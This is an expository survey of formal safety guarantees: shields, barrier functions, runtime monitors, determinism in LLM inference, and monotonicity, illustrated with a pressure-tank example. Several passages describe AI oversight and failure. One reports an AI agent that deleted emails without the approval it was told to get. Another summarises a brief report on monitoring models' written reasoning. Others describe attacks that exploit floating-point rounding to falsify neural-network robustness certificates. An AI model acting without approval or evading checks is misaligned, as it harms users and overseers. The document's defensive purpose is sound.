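Ideally, a planner would compute the best action for every belief. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every POMDP, even with a complete and correct model. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, attribute the difficulty to the infinite number of possible beliefs.

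The safety question is easier. An algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches a goal with probability one and enters a forbidden state with probability zero, although the time needed can grow exponentially. For such a guarantee, a state with a 1% probability matters as much as one with 50%, so the planner can ignore the probabilities and track only the set of states that are still possible. A POMDP with n states has a finite number of such sets, at most 2ⁿ − 1.

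The tank shows how tracking works. Suppose the gauge's error can change between readings but never exceeds 5. The gauge reads 84, and a moment later, with the machine still off, it reads 91. The first reading puts the pressure between 79 and 89, and the second puts it between 86 and 96. Together they put it between 86 and 89, so running is safe. A rule that used only the latest reading would have kept the machine off.

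Carr and colleagues build a shield on this principle. After each action and observation, a state estimator updates the set of possible states. The shield allows an action only if every set of possible states that could result still leaves a safe way to continue. The shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities. If the only aim is to avoid forbidden states, a conservative model is enough.

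They tested the shield in six small grid worlds, where learning programs had to avoid traps, moving robots or an empty fuel tank. With a standard learning method called REINFORCE, they counted violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds:

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
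| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros confirm the theorem in worlds where the shield's model is correct. They don't show what happens when the model omits a transition.

Programs that were told which states were possible but had no shield still made unsafe choices, because the estimator describes only the current situation, and whether a choice is safe depends on what can happen next. The shield could also lead a program to seek information. In one grid world, the program has to reach a door while a faster robot hunts it, and it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked two moves that might have led to a collision. The program scanned, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

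The number of possible sets of states limits the method. One of the six worlds has only 331 states but more than 10⁹⁹ sets of states, although practical methods don't have to list them all. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the problem into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just outside its border, so that its shield can check whether a crossing is safe. This works in environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

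### Barriers with room for error

For systems that move continuously, Dean and colleagues adapt control barrier functions. The ordinary condition, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), assumes that the controller knows the exact state. They evaluate it at the estimated state and subtract an allowance for error:

dh/dt − ε · (c₁ + c₂ · ‖u‖) ≥ −α(h).

Here ε is the largest possible error in the estimate, ‖u‖ is the size of the control input, and c₁ and c₂ measure how quickly the terms of the condition change from one state to another. The allowance for error is the continuous version of adding 5 to the gauge reading. A strong input needs a larger allowance because its effect may depend heavily on the exact state. If ε is zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

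The test case was a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to stay upright. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, the vehicle left the safe set under the ordinary controller but stayed inside it under the robust one. In a more realistic test, a program learned to estimate position and tilt from 800 labelled images taken by a simulated camera. Again, only the robust controller kept the vehicle safe.

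The largest estimation error in the robust controller's run was 0.201, just above the 0.2 that the controller allowed for, so the theorem didn't strictly cover the whole run. The vehicle stayed safe partly because the method is conservative. The guarantee needs a limit on the error in every state, whereas machine-learning research usually reports average errors. Dean and colleagues derive a limit for each state from the number of training examples near it, but they rely on a simplified model of learning.

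There may also be no input that satisfies the stricter condition. In that case, engineers often let the controller violate the condition with a large penalty, so that it always returns an input. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxed controller does not necessarily enforce safety.

### Shields for imperfect perception

Another approach replaces the fixed error limit with a probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) considers an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The network sorts each image into one of 15 states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings.

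They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the network's single estimate into a set of possible states. Engineers first run the network on images for which they know the true state, and record the score it gives that state. They then choose a cut-off that the true state's score exceeded in, say, 95% of cases. For a new image from the same source, the set of states scoring above the cut-off contains the true state with probability at least 95%. The shield allows only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set.

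They prove their guarantee for a shield with perfect perception. Such a shield allows an action if the best possible policy afterwards would keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps at or below λ. Over k steps, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ. The theorem assumes that the system starts in a safe state and never reaches a state where the shield allows no action. The bound can still be weak. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, it is about 96% over 30 steps. The actual risk may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

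Scarbro and colleagues leave the guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images the camera takes. The calibration images may then no longer represent those the network receives.

They collected 5,500 images from a simulated robot that stood in for the aircraft, and used a model of the network's errors to calculate how runs of up to 30 steps would end. With 95% sets, the aircraft rarely got stuck and was more likely to complete its run than one that used the network's single guess. Sets with 99% or 99.5% coverage made failure less likely, but these larger sets left fewer actions that were acceptable in every state, so the aircraft got stuck much more often and completed fewer runs. This is the same trade-off between r and f. "No stuck" may be a reasonable assumption on a taxiway, where an aircraft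 can stop and call for help, but an aircraft in flight would need another fallback.

The chance of at least one miss also grows over time. If misses were independent, a set with a 95% chance of containing the true state at each step would have only a 21% chance of containing it at all 30 steps. With a 99.5% chance at each step, that figure would be 86%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend methods that limit the probability of any miss during the whole operation.

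They also warn against testing each proposed action separately. Suppose a noisy test passes 5% of unsafe actions, and a planner keeps proposing actions until one passes. If all the proposals are unsafe and the test errors are independent, the chance that one passes is 40% within ten attempts and 92% within fifty. The conformal shield avoids this problem because its uncertainty is about the state. If the true state is in the set, every action that the shield allows is acceptable, no matter how many the planner proposes.

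### Monitors that estimate the danger

A shield needs a model good enough to decide which actions are safe, whereas a monitor only has to estimate the risk from the observations and raise an alarm when the risk is too high. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) train monitors for cases such as a plane that is about to land while vehicles move across the runway.

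Their monitors use a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states follow one another with certain probabilities and each state produces observations. Because they learn these probabilities from limited data, they give each one a range instead of a single value, and the ranges narrow as data accumulate. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with these ranges. The learning procedure collects more data where the ranges leave the risk most uncertain.

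A test with two robots compared each monitor with an ideal one, which makes the best possible estimate of risk from the observations alone. A monitor that used a single value for each probability gave a lower estimate than the ideal monitor in almost half of the cases. The monitor that used ranges was conservative, almost always giving a higher estimate. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong about the true danger, because its estimate is based only on the observations.

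The method worked less well when the learner lacked some of the variables that make up the state. In one such test, based on the game of snakes and ladders, even the monitor with ranges sometimes underestimated the risk. In a landing scenario with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from ideal, and a scenario twice that size did not finish within 12 hours. The training data also have to include the true states, so in practice they usually come from a simulator. The monitor therefore doesn't need to see the state, but the method assumes that the simulator contains the right states.

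*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) uses recent history to predict whether each possible action will soon cause a safety violation, instead of tracking states. The method was tested on simulated patients with diabetes, whose meals and delayed response to insulin are hidden from the controller. It kept adults' blood sugar in the target range 82.0% of the time, 7.6 percentage points more than a planner that tracked beliefs, and took about a tenth of the computing time. But adolescents had dangerously low blood sugar less often under the belief-based planner. If every action seems too risky, the program picks the one with the lowest predicted risk, which may still be unsafe. The method can be useful where tracking beliefs is too slow, but it doesn't provide a guarantee like a shield's.

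### Visible reasoning in AI systems

The safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The report draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how this oversight could degrade as AI systems become more capable. A monitor can use the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts as evidence. If a safe model and a dangerous one write similar reasoning, δ is small, and a monitor that reads only that reasoning must miss many dangerous cases or raise many false alarms.

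## Determinism: whether the same action always has the same result

An operator with a perfect gauge knows the current pressure, but the rule depends on the pressure after the next action. The proof for the tank derived that pressure by assuming that each run of the machine adds exactly 4 to the current one.

### Three kinds of model

A model of a system gives what can follow each state and action. It can do this in three ways:

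- A deterministic model gives one next state. Running the machine at 80 leads to 84.
- A nondeterministic model gives a set of possible next states, without probabilities. Running the machine at 80 leads to 84 or 92.
- A stochastic model gives each next state a probability. Running the machine at 80 leads to 84 with probability 0.999 and to 92 with probability 0.001.

Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the difference between nondeterministic and stochastic models as one between possibility and likelihood. Deleting the probabilities from a stochastic model, while keeping every outcome that had a chance above zero, makes it nondeterministic. Turning a nondeterministic model into a stochastic one requires data. Engineers who work on language models use "nondeterminism" more loosely, to mean almost any unexplained variation.

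Nondeterministic models are useful even for systems that an engineer could describe exactly. They can be much smaller than exact models, so software can sometimes verify a safety property on them when the exact model is too large to check.

### Determinism belongs to the model

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that only models can be deterministic, not physical things. A model is deterministic if its inputs fix exactly one behaviour, which requires deciding what counts as an input. In Lee's example, a program receives data while it runs, and the arrival times may affect what it does. Whether the program is a deterministic model depends on whether those times count as inputs. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, adds that defining "behaviour" also requires choosing an observer.

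In the tank example, suppose the machine adds 12 instead of 4 exactly when a valve sticks. If the state is the pressure alone, the same action has two possible results. Adding the valve's position to the state makes the model deterministic again, but creates an observability problem because the operator now has to know that position.

Lee still defends deterministic models. Digital chips are full of thermal noise and manufacturing flaws, yet they perform the same logical function billions of times a second for years. A deterministic model also makes faults easy to define, because any deviation from the model is a fault. If a nondeterministic model allows jumps of both 4 and 12, a jump of 12 is not a reason to inspect the machine.

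A model can leave out something that matters. The programming language C cannot express how long a step takes, although timing affects how a computer-controlled aircraft flies. A newer chip would run the same flight software correctly but with different timing, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the certification. According to Lee, aircraft makers therefore stockpile enough microprocessors for a whole production run, which may last 50 years.

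*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) agrees with most of this but holds that only probabilistic models apply to processes on the scale of quantum mechanics. Lee thinks that quantum physics can be read as a deterministic model and that Newton's laws leave some outcomes open. If two billiard balls of different mass hit a third from opposite sides at the same instant, more than one result satisfies the laws. A safety proof doesn't depend on who is right, as long as its model is conservative.

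### The system and the decision rule

The tank and the operator's rule can each be deterministic or not. If the operator tosses a coin at 72 to decide whether to run the machine, the rule is random even though the tank is still deterministic. The coin toss is safe because both actions are safe at 72. The proof requires that every action the rule might choose is safe, and that the rule the operator uses is the one in the proof. The rule doesn't have to choose the same action every time, so a shield can protect a system whose learning program acts at random.

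The shield itself must work every time. If it failed to block the machine at 96 once in a thousand times, the tank would burst that often, even if the machine were perfectly predictable.

### A machine that sometimes adds 12

Suppose that once in a thousand runs, at random, the machine adds 12. The operator keeps the old rule and runs the machine if the pressure plus 4 is below 100. When the machine stops for good, the operator lowers the pressure to 60 and starts another filling.

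A surge at 84 or below is harmless, because it takes the pressure to 96 at most, but a surge at 88 or 92 bursts the tank. A normal filling includes one run at 88 and one at 92, so the chance of a burst per filling is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%. Over 1,000 fillings, the chance of at least one burst is about 86%.

To repair the rule, the operator runs the machine only if the pressure plus 12 is below 100. The last run then starts at 84, and the machine stops at 88 after seven runs instead of nine. Line 3 of the induction now needs only "running adds at most 12", and the guarantee is again that the tank never bursts. This guarantee doesn't depend on how often surges happen, so the rule would be just as safe if every second run were a surge.

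An operator who can't give up those two runs can keep the old rule and accept a weaker guarantee, such as "no burst with probability at least 1 − δ over N steps". If each filling counts as a step, the guarantee could be 95% over 25 fillings, since 0.998²⁵ is just over 95%. If the machine stopped at 92, only the run at 88 would be at risk, and the same 95% would cover 51 fillings. Both figures depend on the surge rate. If surges are twice as common as the operator believes, the old rule's probability of no burst over 25 fillings falls to about 90%.

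### How risk per step accumulates

Let ε be the probability of harm in one step, given that no harm has happened so far. The system survives the first step with probability 1 − ε. It survives the first two with probability (1 − ε)², and N steps with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. The probability of harm within N steps is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

| Risk per step (ε) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
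|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 86% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

When the number of steps reaches 1/ε, the chance of harm is about 63% for any small ε. Making each step ten times safer allows about ten times as many steps at the same overall risk. Harm still becomes almost certain over enough steps, because the chance of avoiding it, (1 − ε)ᴺ, approaches zero as N grows for every constant ε above zero.

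The risk over many steps can be bounded even when the steps aren't independent. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the risk at the next step is at least ε after every harmless history, the probability of harm within N steps is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If the risk is instead at most ε after every such history, the same formula gives an upper limit. A safety guarantee needs this upper limit, and Dalrymple and colleagues' bound for world models is based on it.

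The tank has a chance of lasting for ever only if the risk of bursting shrinks fast enough from one filling to the next. If the risk is 0.2% in the first filling and halves each time, the risks add up to 0.4%, so the tank has at least a 99.6% chance of never bursting. If the risk in filling k is 0.2% divided by k, it also falls towards zero, but the sum grows without limit. The tank is then certain to burst eventually, though it may take an extremely long time.

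Shen and colleagues apply the theorem to AI agents, which use a language model and software tools to carry out tasks. In their example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. After a long, unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume, and it starts deleting without approval. The researchers ran 515 matched pairs of tasks with GPT-5.5. In 11.5% of the pairs, the agent acted safely when the current request repeated the safety rule, but unsafely when the rule appeared only earlier in the conversation.

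Their remedy restores the old rule to the request and adds a deterministic checker that examines each action before it takes effect. With both in place, GPT-5.5 produced no such failures in the tests. This doesn't show that ε is zero, because detecting a small failure rate takes very many trials. Shen and colleagues accept that risk remains if, for example, the first component fails to extract the rule.

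### Worst-case and probabilistic shields

A worst-case shield uses a nondeterministic model and allows an action only if every possible result is safe. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, write out the condition for software that stands between an AI agent and its tools. A state x belongs to the safe set C only if

for every proposal a, there is an intervention u such that, for every disturbance d, the next state is in C.

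When the software chooses an action, it knows the agent's proposal but not the disturbance. An operator who knew in advance whether the next run would be a surge could safely run the machine at 92 in 999 cases out of 1,000, but one who has to choose without knowing can't safely run it there at all.

Worst-case shields assume a complete list of outcomes. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that, to guarantee safety, these shields block every action that could lead to harm, however small the probability, and that this may rule out most of the available actions. Markov decision processes (MDPs) are stochastic models whose state the controller can see.

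Probabilistic shields allow some risk, but they need probabilities that stay the same over time. The common kind checks each action separately. A shield that allowed any run with at most a 0.1% chance of bursting the tank would work exactly like the old rule. It would permit the runs at 88 and 92 in every filling and let the risk build up to 86%. The widely used δ-shields limit how much each action may add to the lowest achievable risk. Heck and colleagues show that they also guarantee nothing about the total risk.

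A shield that counts the runs it allows can do better. Suppose the tank's owner accepts a 1% risk over the tank's whole life. The shield could allow a total of ten runs at 88 or 92, and after that always stop the machine at 88. The total risk is at most ten times 0.1%, or 1%, even over an unlimited horizon. The shield's decision then depends on how many of these runs it has already allowed, as well as on the pressure.

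Unlike a worst-case shield, a probabilistic shield can't always keep the risk within the limit and also leave every acceptable agent alone, even if it has memory. Heck and colleagues prove this using a model like this one. An agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a disastrous one, and the acceptable risk is 50%. An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but one that would choose it in both is not. The shield observes only the room the agent has entered, so when the agent chooses the disastrous action there, the shield has no way to distinguish an acceptable agent from the unacceptable one.

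One solution is to decide in advance which risks to allow, for example only those in the first room. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step from records of past behaviour. These shields are guaranteed to keep within the limit and block much less than a worst-case shield, but they can need a very large set of records. A simpler shield uses the worst case for everything it has no information about. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield, so using probabilities had no benefit.

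When the probabilities are uncertain, the designer can use ranges, as Skurka and colleagues do in their monitors. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its shield on the worst values in these ranges. If the records give a surge rate between 0.05% and 0.3%, the shield uses 0.3%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses ranges, and its shield applies the same test to each action as Scarbro and colleagues' shield for perfect perception. That shield's guarantee may no longer hold in states the system reaches later, because it does not track the risk already taken.

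Some designs use both worst-case and probabilistic shields. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) tested both in simulated cars and extended the worst-case shields to handle observations that arrive late.

### A failure that the model omits

Suppose the machine can also jam and add 20 to the pressure. The repaired rule runs the machine at 84, and a jam there takes the pressure to 104. The nondeterministic model lists only increases of 4 and 12, and the stochastic model gives those two increases probabilities that add up to 1. Both models omit jams entirely rather than including them as unlikely events, so every figure calculated from them holds only if jams never happen.

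A wrong probability is easier to deal with than a missing outcome. If the surge rate is 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the old rule's chance of a burst in 1,000 fillings is 91% instead of 86%, and an engineer can work out in advance how that chance varies with the rate. An engineer can't find a missing outcome this way, and using a wider range for the surge rate doesn't help, because the range still describes only surges of 12. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the jam is a case in which the argument is unsound.

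The designer of a nondeterministic model has to leave some outcomes out, and the guarantee then depends on that choice. Lee considers how to model a computer whose memory a stray particle might alter. A model that allowed the memory to change arbitrarily between any two operations would cover every such event, but it would be useless because the program could then do anything. Likewise, if the tank's machine might add any amount, no run could be guaranteed safe.

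### Rounding errors in neural networks

A decision rule can also differ from its own model, even when the system behaves as expected. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of operations can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

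This matters for proofs about neural networks that classify images. Such a proof typically shows that every image within a certain distance of a given image gets the same label. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a proof false. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier only just certified it, found the image within the permitted distance that was closest to being misclassified, and changed that image very slightly until rounding put it in another class. Their certified images were specially prepared, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations for unaltered test images too.

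Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how serious the problem is for a certifier that is itself formally verified and computes without rounding. The certifier accepts an image if

lead > L · d,

where the lead is the winning class's score minus a rival's, L limits how fast the lead can change as the image changes, and d is the permitted distance. For three normally trained networks Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the usual distances, a search found none for ordinary test images.

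The result changed when an attacker could choose the network's weights. Murray added a million to every value in one layer of a digit-reading network and cancelled it in the next. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network still read 98.33% of the test digits correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For at least 24 of those, a nearby image received a different label. Similar changes to a network that classifies small colour photographs made at least 7.9% of its certificates false.

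Murray's repair adds an allowance to the right-hand side of the condition, large enough to cover rounding anywhere within the distance d, much like adding 5 to the reading of a gauge that may be wrong by 5. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had disproved. It lost few valid ones except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the certifier that Murray ran is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct.

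The order of operations may vary between runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore treat the network's output as the set of all results that the possible orders could produce, and require a proof to cover the whole set. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

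Verifying the actual program code would close the gap, but the tools are weak. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no usable answer in the rest.

### Language models that answer differently to the same input

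A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks from the likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so the same input should give the same output.

In practice, the same action often has different results. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that one model gave 80 different responses when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

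Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can produce different text from the same prompt because the number of requests its server handles at once varies. The server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give slightly different sums. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can reverse their order, and all the later text builds on the new choice. A popular explanation had been that thousands of parallel calculations finish in a random order.

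This is a practical example of Lee's point about inputs. The server is deterministic given all the requests it is handling, but nondeterministic to a user who knows only one of those requests.

The effects can be large. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran models at temperature zero in 12 settings that differed only in the type and number of chips and the batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the settings of about 9 percentage points with 16-bit numbers and zero with 32-bit numbers. Higher precision makes ties less likely to flip, but they still can. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

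Stored results are another hidden input. To save time, servers keep intermediate results from earlier requests and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this reuse on 80 tasks in which an agent had to call software tools, sending requests one at a time to remove the effect of batches. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token. For one model, runs that reused results diverged from runs that calculated them afresh in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits. Both kinds of run repeated exactly when the researchers restored the stored results to the same condition before each run, so the server was deterministic if its stored state was counted as part of the input. In a separate test on school mathematics, individual answers changed between right and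 wrong without a detectable change in overall accuracy.

Engineers have several remedies. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the basic calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, its fastest version took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds before the change. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another widely used server program, adopted the method. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the sizes of the calculations that the server runs, and processes text 15% to 324% faster than the batch-independent method. At temperatures above zero, the operator also has to fix the random numbers that select the tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes.

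*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a server as deterministic if the same text and random-number state always produce bit-for-bit identical scores for the next token, whatever else the server is doing. Existing deterministic modes did not meet this standard. On one of the two models tested, all four configurations gave mismatches under every kind of variation, including different batches and reused results. The paper's own server, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It has a machine-checked proof, which assumes that the compiler translating the code for the chip is correct.

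A developer who tests a request on a quiet server may not see the answer that users get at a busy hour. If the language model is the decision rule, a guarantee needs either a server like Vosti or a proof that covers every answer the model might give. If a shield checks each action before it takes effect, the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the language model gives the same answer each time. Determinism also doesn't make an answer right. Qin and colleagues point out that a server can meet their definition while producing text that differs from what the model should produce. Similarly, a deterministic agent that wrongly deletes an email will repeat the mistake whenever the same situation recurs.

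## Monotonicity: whether "safer" has a consistent direction

The tank's proof relied on two kinds of monotonicity: stopping never raises the pressure (line 4), and a lower pressure is never more dangerous than a higher one.

### Three meanings of "safer"

Engineers who assume monotonicity may be making any of three claims:

- State monotonicity: a state further from the threshold is never more dangerous than a closer one. In the tank, 70 is no more dangerous than 80.
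- Intervention monotonicity: a stronger intervention never increases the danger. Stopping the machine is never worse than letting it run.
- Component monotonicity: repairing a part never makes the whole system fail. Reliability engineers call a system with this property coherent, provided it also meets two simpler conditions.

Safety can be monotonic in one quantity but not in another. For example, a car may be safer the further it is from a wall, but it is not always safer the harder it brakes, because braking hard on ice makes it spin.

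Monotonicity has a different meaning in logic, where a system is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. The logic used in the proof about the tank is monotonic in this sense, whether or not the tank itself behaves monotonically. But an engineer who judges the tank safe would withdraw that judgement on learning that the walls have corroded, so the engineer's reasoning is non-monotonic.

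### Checking only the worst corner

Control theorists define monotonicity through the way a system moves. According to *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026), a control system is monotone if

x₁ ≤ x₂, u₁ ≤ u₂ and d₁ ≤ d₂ together imply f(x₁, u₁, d₁) ≤ f(x₂, u₂, d₂).

The state is x, the control input is u, d is an external disturbance, and the function f gives the next state. The paper's applications include biology, traffic flow and small electricity grids. If harm means exceeding a threshold, this property implies state monotonicity. A tank that starts lower stays lower at every later step under the same inputs and disturbances, so any sequence of them that is safe from a starting level of 80 is also safe from 70.

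Monotonicity is useful in practice because one calculation can replace many. Suppose the pressure is between 86 and 89, and a run adds between 3 and 5. The highest possible result is 89 plus 5, or 94, and no other combination needs checking. With ten uncertain quantities, there are 1,024 combinations of extreme values and infinitely many in between. In a monotone system, none of them can give a higher result than the combination of all the highest values.

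Monotonicity also makes safe sets easier to store. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses lower sets. If a lower set contains a state, it also contains every state below it. A computer needs to store only the highest states in the set, because they determine the rest. A grid of 100 pressures by 100 temperatures has 10,000 states, but a lower set on that grid has at most 100 highest states.

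### When a single trigger level is the best rule

With only one dimension, a lower set on a grid has a single highest element, and the safe set reduces to a trigger level. For the tank, one trigger level gives the best possible safe rule under three conditions:

1. One number, the pressure, contains everything that matters for the danger.
2. If one more run is safe at some pressure, it is safe at every lower pressure.
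3. Stopping is safe wherever the rule would stop.

By condition 2, a run is safe exactly when the pressure is below some level c. A safe rule therefore allows runs only below c. So the rule "run whenever the pressure is below c" allows every run that any safe rule allows, and condition 3 makes this rule safe.

If temperature also matters, condition 1 fails, and the trigger pressure has to vary with temperature. An operator who uses a single trigger pressure has to choose the one for the hottest case, and will stop too early on cold days.

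If the operator accepts some risk in exchange for output, state monotonicity alone doesn't justify a single trigger level. Suppose these are the chances of an eventual burst:

| Pressure | If the machine runs | If the machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 80 | 5% | 1% |
| 90 | 6% | 8% |

Both actions become more dangerous as the pressure rises. Yet if a run's output is worth less than a four-point increase in risk, the best rule is to run at 60, stop at 80 and run again at 90. A single trigger level is best if, as the pressure rises, the extra risk of running rather than stopping never falls and the value of a run never increases. The extra risk then either outweighs the value at every pressure from some level up, or never outweighs it.

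A rule can also be monotone itself. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that continually estimates the risk from a deployed AI and intervenes when the estimate is too high. Banerjee and Raju prove that their threshold policy never assigns a weaker intervention to a higher estimated risk. This property is sensible, but the proof doesn't establish that a stronger intervention makes the AI less dangerous.

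### Deleting the safer outcomes from a model

*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) uses state monotonicity to speed up calculations of how likely a system is to stay safe. In its main example, a self-driving car approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stop in time. The paper divides the possible distances and speeds into cells to make the calculation finite. Two cars that start in the same cell can be in different cells a moment later, so the model is nondeterministic and the number of cases grows quickly.

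If a state s can lead to either s₁ or s₂, and s₁ counts as safer, they shrink the model by deleting the transition to s₁ and keeping the one to s₂.

The exact assumption needs two terms. A strategy picks one next state wherever the model allows several. A worst strategy is one that makes the overall probability of safety as low as possible. An engineer who knows the system then ranks some of the states, writing s₁ ≽ s₂ for "s₁ is at least as safe as s₂". Some pairs can stay unranked, such as a slow car close to the obstacle and a fast one further away. The assumption of monotonic safety is that

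if s₁ ≽ s₂, then P(safe from s₁) ≥ P(safe from s₂) under every worst strategy.

According to the trimming theorem, trimming doesn't change the lowest probability of safety if this assumption is true and every run of the model ends after finitely many steps. The proof goes as follows.

1. Let σ be a worst strategy in the full model. If σ doesn't use the deleted transition, it still exists in the trimmed model, and the lowest probability is the same.
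2. Otherwise, σ goes from s to s₁. Let σ′ be identical except that it goes from s to s₂.
3. Under both strategies, P(safe) = P(safe and never in s) + P(reaching s) · P(safe from s). Since no run can return to s, the switch affects only the last factor.
4. By the assumption, that factor is no higher under σ′ than under σ. So σ′ is at least as bad as σ. No strategy is worse than σ, so the two are equally bad.
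5. The trimmed model contains σ′, so it has the same lowest probability as the full model.

The engineer can repeat this for every state. A worst strategy in the trimmed model is also a worst strategy in the full one, so the assumption remains true after each deletion.

If the assumption is false, any error overstates safety. Trimming only removes strategies, so it can never lower the calculated minimum. If the deleted transition was in fact the more dangerous one, the calculated level of safety may be higher than the full model would give.

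### A car that is safer one metre closer

Cleaveland and colleagues construct a case where a car is not always safer further from an obstacle. The car approaches at 11 metres per second and can brake at 10 metres per second squared. At the start of each one-second step, its camera detects the obstacle with probability 1 − d/20, where d is the distance in metres. The car holds its speed during the step. If it detected the obstacle, its speed drops by 10 metres per second at the end of the step, or to zero if it was already slower than that. A distance of zero or less counts as a collision.

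From 13 metres, the chance of detection is 0.35. If the car detects the obstacle, it is 2 metres away after one step and moving at 1 metre per second. If it doesn't, it is 2 metres away at full speed and will crash in the next step. At 2 metres the chance of detection is 0.90, and a car that detects the obstacle there comes to rest 1 metre from it. A car that misses it rolls on to 1 metre, from where the next step takes it into the obstacle whether it brakes or not. The chance of avoiding a collision is

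0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315.

From 14 metres, the chance of detection is only 0.30. A car that brakes is then 3 metres away at 1 metre per second and has two more chances to see the obstacle, one at 3 metres and one at 2. The chance of avoiding a collision is

0.30 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.90) = 0.30 × 0.985 = 0.2955.

So the car is safe about 31.5% of the time from 13 metres and 29.6% from 14. The extra metre gives it another chance to stop at the end, but the first detection matters more, and the camera sees better up close. The same calculation for nearby distances gives:

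| Starting distance | Chance of avoiding a collision |
|---|---|
| 12 m | 0% |
| 13 m | 31.5% |
| 14 m | 29.6% |
| 15 m | 24.9% |
| 16 m | 20.0% |

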